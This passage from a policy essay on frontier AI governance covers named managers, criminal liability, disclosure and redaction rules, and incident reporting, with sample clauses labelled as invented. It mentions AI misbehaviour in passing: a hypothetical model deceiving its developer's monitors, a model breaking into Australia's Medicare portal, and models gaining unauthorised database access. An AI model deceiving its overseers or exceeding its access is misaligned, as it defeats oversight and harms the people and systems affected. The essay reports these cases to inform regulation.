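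Without named managers, though, a committee can make it harder to tell who is responsible. If a board committee approved a dangerous training run, every executive would have the excuse that senior bankers used after the financial crisis, that the decision was collective. Six chief executives personally signed the accord, but signing a promise for a company does not make anyone personally answerable for keeping it.

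### Criminal liability

Australia is considering stronger measures. On 10 November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare incident, and it plans to introduce AI legislation, with a new safety regulator, in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), officials are to consider two changes to criminal law under the eighth recommendation. One would punish "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The other would make it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed, if that failure allows the conduct to happen. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* says that no other country has legislated liability on those terms.

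The offence would fill a gap in hacking laws, which usually apply only to people who meant to gain access. It appears that nobody at OpenAI meant to. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded". Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution, but the police have not opened a criminal investigation, saying they had received no formal report of a crime.

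Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The recommendation does not specify whether an AI company would have to prove that it took reasonable steps, or prosecutors would have to prove that it did not. A good safety case would be the company's main defence if it had to prove this. If the burden fell on prosecutors, they would need to understand the developer's monitoring well enough to show a jury what was missing.

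Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". But the proposed offence would apply to companies, and a convicted company would normally pay a fine, so the offence would not address his complaint.

Walsh's point about wealth also applies to individuals. Suppose an executive owns $1 billion of Alder's shares, and launching a month early would raise their value by 1%, or $10 million. If she thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of being fined for it, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to outweigh the gain. Carlos Abarca's fine over the failure at TSB was about a thousandth of that. A ban from senior posts would worry many founders more than a fine they could afford. The law should also stop companies from paying their managers' fines, as the FCA's rules already do.

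Prison is the one penalty that money cannot soften, but it suits only a few kinds of conduct, such as lying to the regulator about test results or defying an order to stop. A manager who does either knows what she is doing, and a prosecutor can often prove it from documents. Criminalising poor judgement about a new technology would punish managers for mistakes that experts also make. It could also discourage reporting, because a manager who might go to prison over an incident has a strong reason to want it kept quiet. This is one argument for the protections Australia is considering for developers that disclose incidents promptly.

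The thinkablereview opinion essay *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* argues that legislators should rely on general laws against wrongdoing instead of a specialist regulator. Under this approach, company leaders would risk ruin if they failed to invest in preventing harmful incidents, but could choose how to prevent them. This is attractive for break-ins like the one at Medicare, where courts can examine the damage afterwards and other developers can learn from the verdict, but a verdict would come too late for a catastrophe. Without a regulator to consult, a prosecutor would also struggle to say what the leader should have done.

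### A sample clause on named managers

No legislature has proposed the following clause, which is an invented illustration.

> 1. A developer must name one senior manager for each of these: large training runs, internal use of unreleased models, release, model security, evaluation, and incident response. The manager responsible for evaluation may not also be responsible for training runs or release.
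> 2. The chief executive must sign every safety case, and answers for any responsibility in paragraph 1 that nobody holds.
> 3. A named manager must be able to stop the activity she answers for or, if she is responsible for evaluation, report directly to the board. She must control the money and staff that the work requires. If someone in another company or country holds that power, the developer must name that person.
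> 4. Anyone who overrules a named manager must record the reasons, send them to the regulator within 24 hours, and answer for the decision.
> 5. When a developer breaches this Act, the regulator may fine the responsible manager or ban her from such posts if she did not take the steps that a person in her post could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator must judge her by what she knew or should have known at the time. It need not show that anyone suffered harm.
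> 6. A person who knowingly gives the regulator false information about a catastrophic risk, or knowingly defies an order to stop a model, commits an offence punishable by up to five years in prison. A developer may not pay or insure a manager's fine.

Paragraph 1 requires small developers to find a separate head of evaluation, whom some will struggle to afford. Paragraph 2 makes the chief executive responsible for anything not assigned to someone else, which is a good reason to fill the posts but may lead to hurried appointments. Large companies will dislike paragraph 3 because it takes money and authority away from the executives who now control them. A foreign parent company may refuse to name anyone.

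Under paragraph 4, some managers will avoid objecting formally because they know the regulator will hear of it, and some executives will press managers to withdraw objections before they count as formal. A longer deadline would give people time to calm down, but the regulator might then learn of a dispute only after the release. Paragraph 5 lets the regulator act over a skipped test even if nobody was hurt, so the regulator will sometimes punish managers whose models were harmless. Leaving the burden of proof with the regulator protects careful managers who keep poor notes, but it also protects careless managers.

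Under paragraph 6, a reckless executive cannot be imprisoned if she tells the truth and obeys every order. A wider offence would cover her, but juries would have to decide how much risk was too much, and honest managers would have to guess what a jury might decide.

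## Deciding what is published, reported and kept confidential

The law must also settle who, besides the regulator, may see Alder's safety case and its list of named managers. Staff at the Nimrod's home base could have corrected many of the errors in the aircraft's safety case if they had known it existed, and publishing a case lets far more people check it. But the safety case also describes how Alder's filters might fail, which could help an attacker.

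### Who should see each part

A developer can publish a piece of information, give it only to the regulator, or keep it on its own premises, where officials may inspect but not copy it. The following division would suit most safety cases.

| Part of the safety case | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and thresholds | Public | The people exposed to a risk can judge whether it is acceptable, and the number doesn't help an attacker |
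| Arguments | Public, with few redactions | Outsiders can find gaps, such as the accomplice missing from Alder's case |
| Test results | Public for totals, including bad ones. Regulator for questions and transcripts | Detailed biology results could teach dangerous steps, and developers could train models on published questions |
| Weaknesses already repaired | Public | Other developers may have the same fault |
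| Weaknesses not yet repaired | Regulator | A description would help an attacker |
| Security details | Company, with official inspection | Thieves could steal any extra copy |
| Managers' names | Public for names and posts. Regulator for full statements of responsibilities | Outsiders can see who answers for a decision, but the full statements describe how the company guards its models |

Companies will resist publishing risk thresholds, because a figure such as "a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of mass death" would attract bad press. But the public would bear that risk, so it has a strong claim to know the number.

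Whether to publish managers' names is harder to decide. Britain's FCA publishes a register of senior managers at financial firms. New York and Illinois will publish lists of large developers but leave out the contact people. AI executives may receive threats, and foreign spies would like to know who guards a model, so the law could exempt the head of model security from being named publicly.

### The costs of publishing

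Suppose Alder's specialists find that its filters miss a dangerous question when a user splits it across several accounts. Publishing the fault at once would help attackers, but if Alder never publishes it, other developers may not notice the same fault in their own filters. People who find flaws in software usually give the maker time to repair them, often 90 days, before publishing the details. Alder could give itself a similar period to repair a model on its own servers. But some faults in models take longer to repair, and Alder can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

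Companies tend to claim more protection for trade secrets than they need. A rival could profit from knowing how Alder trained its model, but it would gain little from knowing that 12 of 100 novices completed a laboratory task. Alder may still call that figure a trade secret if it is embarrassing, so somebody outside the company has to check such claims.

Publication may also make authors less candid. If Alder's staff know of 20 weaknesses, they might list all 20 in a confidential document but only 12 in a public one. The regulator would then learn of more weaknesses through the public version only if outsiders found at least nine that it didn't list. Nobody has measured how much publication affects candor in safety cases.

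Aviation reduces the problem by removing names. Since 1976, American pilots have reported their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which publishes the reports without identifying anyone. That works because there are many pilots, but with only five or ten frontier developers, readers could often guess which company an anonymous report described. It is more practical for Alder to write a full version for the regulator and a shorter one for the public, provided the two do not contradict each other.

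### The disclosure clauses compared

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Framework, and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report each year | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Redaction | The developer decides and gives reasons | Same | Same | The developer may remove sensitive commercial and security details |
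| False statements | Banned, except for reasonable statements made in good faith | Same | Same | The AI Act allows fines for misleading the Commission |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for staff who manage catastrophic risk | Nothing in the act | As in California | Signatories promise not to retaliate against people who report to authorities |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
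| Imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |

All three state laws let a developer redact whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. It doesn't need permission to redact, and neither California nor New York requires an official to compare the redacted and full versions.

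The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill does better because it lets auditors read the unredacted versions. It also makes the redaction rule part of the audit. A developer may require auditors to read the documents on its premises and may restrict their note-taking. But the developer then sends the state only a redacted copy of the audit report, so officials may know less about a company's weaknesses than the auditor it hired. The bill also requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, which would help outsiders compare many models.

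The state bans on false statements also cover voluntary ones, such as a reassuring blog post. They apply to every frontier developer, but the penalties apply only to large ones, so a smaller company that misleads the public about catastrophic risk faces no fine under these acts.

The bans on false statements encourage vagueness unless the law also requires specific statements. If Alder publishes a threshold of 1 in 10,000, someone may later show that the figure was wrong, and Alder would have to defend it as reasonable. But hardly anyone could prove Alder wrong if it wrote only that it "applies appropriate safeguards".

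**Whistleblowers** can reveal problems missing from published documents. In California, an employee whose job includes managing the risk of serious incidents may report a substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who can investigate it. The statute does not protect her if she goes to a newspaper. If she sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have treated her the same way without the report. The statute's text, as reproduced by AGORA, also lets a court award her legal fees.

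Staff in other jobs have narrower protection. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) points out that California's general employment law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute. An engineer outside the risk team would therefore be protected if she reported that her company had broken its own framework, but less protected if she reported a danger that broke no law. This matters because the state acts forbid so little. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's act has no whistleblower section. Employees there must therefore rely on the state's general law.

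California's legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, they added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed protections for contractors who report dangers. They also moved companies' assessments of risk from internal use out of public documents and into confidential summaries for the state. Excluding contractors looks like a mistake, because the traffic that Anthropic's weapons filters missed came from contractors, who may be well placed to notice such a gap.

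### When a developer must report an incident

The states' deadlines differ in both length and starting point. Suppose Alder's engineers find strong signs on 1 March 2027 that a model has been deceiving the company's monitors in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. They finish investigating and confirm it on 22 March. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, and Alder would argue that it discovered nothing until 22 March, so its report would be due on 6 April. In New York, under the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026), the 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Alder would have to report by 4 March and could amend the report later. Illinois uses the same test.

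New York's rule is better for the public because the state can respond while the company is still investigating, though it will also produce more false alarms.

What counts as an incident matters more than the deadline. All three states require developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
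- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can happen before any harm is done. The first and third require a death or injury, while the second can also be met by more than $1 billion of property damage. If a thief copied Alder's best model, Alder would have no duty under these clauses to tell the state until the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. By then the thief might have made many more copies. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, legislators deliberately limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The definition also would not clearly cover a break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare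 portal, which injured nobody.

Under the EU Code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days. According to Kodama and Chen, the limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Allowing longer for a death than for a power cut makes sense because tracing a death to a model can take time, while officials may still be able to contain a failing power grid. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include an analysis of the root cause. The American laws let a developer amend its first report but do not require it to explain the cause.

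The public will learn little directly from incident reports, because California, New York and Illinois exempt them from their public records laws. Each state will instead publish an annual summary of anonymous, combined information, starting on 1 January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If California received only two reports in a year, officials would have to either describe them too vaguely for anyone to learn from them or include enough detail for readers to guess which companies were involved.

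### What outsiders learned from published frameworks

Publication has at least made it possible to compare developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees with a score can say exactly what it disputes.

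Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Subject | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
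| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is the most useful result because a company cannot easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. The gap is widest in governance, where developers can copy long-established practices from other industries. Yet the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, which suggests that the whole industry is weak at it. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate.

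Stelling and colleagues found that companies often say they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and often don't make clear who makes the final decision. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. The researchers concluded that the frameworks are more useful for helping companies improve than for helping outsiders hold companies to account.

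The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, so a careless company with a well-drafted framework might outscore a careful company with a short one. The researchers acknowledge that scoring is partly subjective and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They worked at SaferAI, which had helped to develop the standard they used. They published in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so the scores describe voluntary frameworks. Someone should repeat the scoring now, because higher scores in 2026 would be the first evidence that a legal duty to publish improves what companies promise.

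Published documents have also exposed policy changes and weak arguments. Because Anthropic's old policy was public, outsiders could see that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. METR criticized Anthropic's claims about automated research, and the company planned changes in response. These are real benefits, but nobody has shown that publication has made a model safer.

### California's first year

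SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, examines how to put that approach into practice. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence. Public bodies then check what the companies say.

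The report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" but says it should not be the last. In the year since the law passed, models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so risks that were once hypothetical are now documented. Ziosi and colleagues want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two requests concern the "verify" half of "trust but verify", which suggests that California has so far trusted companies more than it has checked them. Since finishing work on the report, one co-author has joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives incident reports. The move to Anthropic is a reason to read the report's praise for the law with some care.

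Of the three states, only California could already have penalized a company for breaking these publication rules, because the other two acts have not taken effect. The summary of *Trust but Verify* mentions no lawsuit or fine, but this is only weak evidence that there has been none, and an investigation could stay confidential until the attorney general files a case. Even a complete lack of lawsuits could mean that companies are complying or that their promises are too vague to break. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as violating a framework is still legally unclear.

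### Whether transparency should come first

John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same difficulty as an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure gives legislators information for writing better rules later, and a flawed disclosure requirement is easier to correct than a flawed licensing system.

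The opposing view is that disclosure without a required standard lets each company set its own. A developer could publish a framework that tolerated a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, follow it, and still comply with SB 53. Public criticism might prevent this, but it is less effective when standards slip gradually. Several frameworks that Stelling's team studied measure risk relative to competitors, so if every developer becomes slightly less careful, each can still report that it is no worse than the rest.

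Disclosure alone has sometimes changed behaviour. A 1986 law required American factories to publish how much of certain toxic chemicals they released, but set no new limits on the amount. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, although part of the fall came from changes in how factories counted. Residents could compare releases from year to year and between factories. AI frameworks provide no figure that can be compared in this way, so the public has much less evidence with which to press developers to change.

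The case for transparency first also depends on disclosures giving legislators the evidence they need. Catastrophes are too rare to learn from, so most of that evidence will have to come from near misses, but the three state laws exclude most near misses from incident reporting. A legislature that chose transparency first because the science is immature should at least collect the data needed to improve the science.

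Even without a perfect standard, legislators could require each developer to publish a numerical limit for each catastrophic risk, explain it, and get the regulator's consent before loosening it. The limits would be rough, but the public could compare them to see which company accepted the most risk, and legislators could use them as a starting point if they later wanted to set one limit for every developer.

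### A sample clause on disclosure and redaction

This clause is invented for illustration and does not appear in any law.

> Before releasing a model, a developer must publish the claims, thresholds and arguments in its safety case, the total results of its tests, the number of known weaknesses it has not repaired, and the names of its responsible managers. It must give the regulator the full safety case. It may redact a passage only if publishing it would help someone cause serious harm, weaken security, or reveal a trade secret, and it may not redact a claim, a threshold or the total result of a test. It must explain each redaction, and the regulator may order it to restore the passage. It must publish a withheld weakness within 90 days of repairing it. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, including by leaving something out, unless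 the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An honest record of a weakness is not in itself a breach of this Act. A developer must tell the regulator within 72 hours of having reason to believe that someone has stolen a model, that a model has entered a system without permission, or that a safeguard described in a safety case has failed, even if nobody was hurt. If anyone is in imminent danger, it must warn them and the regulator within 24 hours. It may not silence or punish anyone who works for it, including a contractor, for reporting a danger or a breach to the regulator.

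The count of unrepaired weaknesses in paragraph 1 could put honest developers at a disadvantage, because a company that searched thoroughly might list 40 weaknesses while a careless one listed five. Omitting the count would avoid unfair comparisons, but readers would not know how much the developer had withheld. Paragraph 2 gives the regulator a lot to read, and developers will go to court over some trade secrets. Attackers may also learn something by combining passages that look harmless separately.

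Under paragraph 3, a developer never has to publish a weakness that it cannot repair. The regulator would have to warn other developers privately, and some of them might leak the warning. Paragraph 4's protection for honest records may help a company that knew about a danger and did little, although the company would still have to meet its other duties. Without that protection, the company's lawyers would tell engineers to write less down.

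Paragraph 5 will produce many reports about events that turn out not to matter. If five developers each sent three a week, the regulator would receive 780 a year, and its staff could miss an important one. A narrower definition would reduce the work, but most near misses would go unreported. Under paragraph 6, some reports will be mistaken and a few malicious, and contractors may see only part of what happened, so the regulator will need investigators who can judge whether a report is accurate before they accuse anyone.
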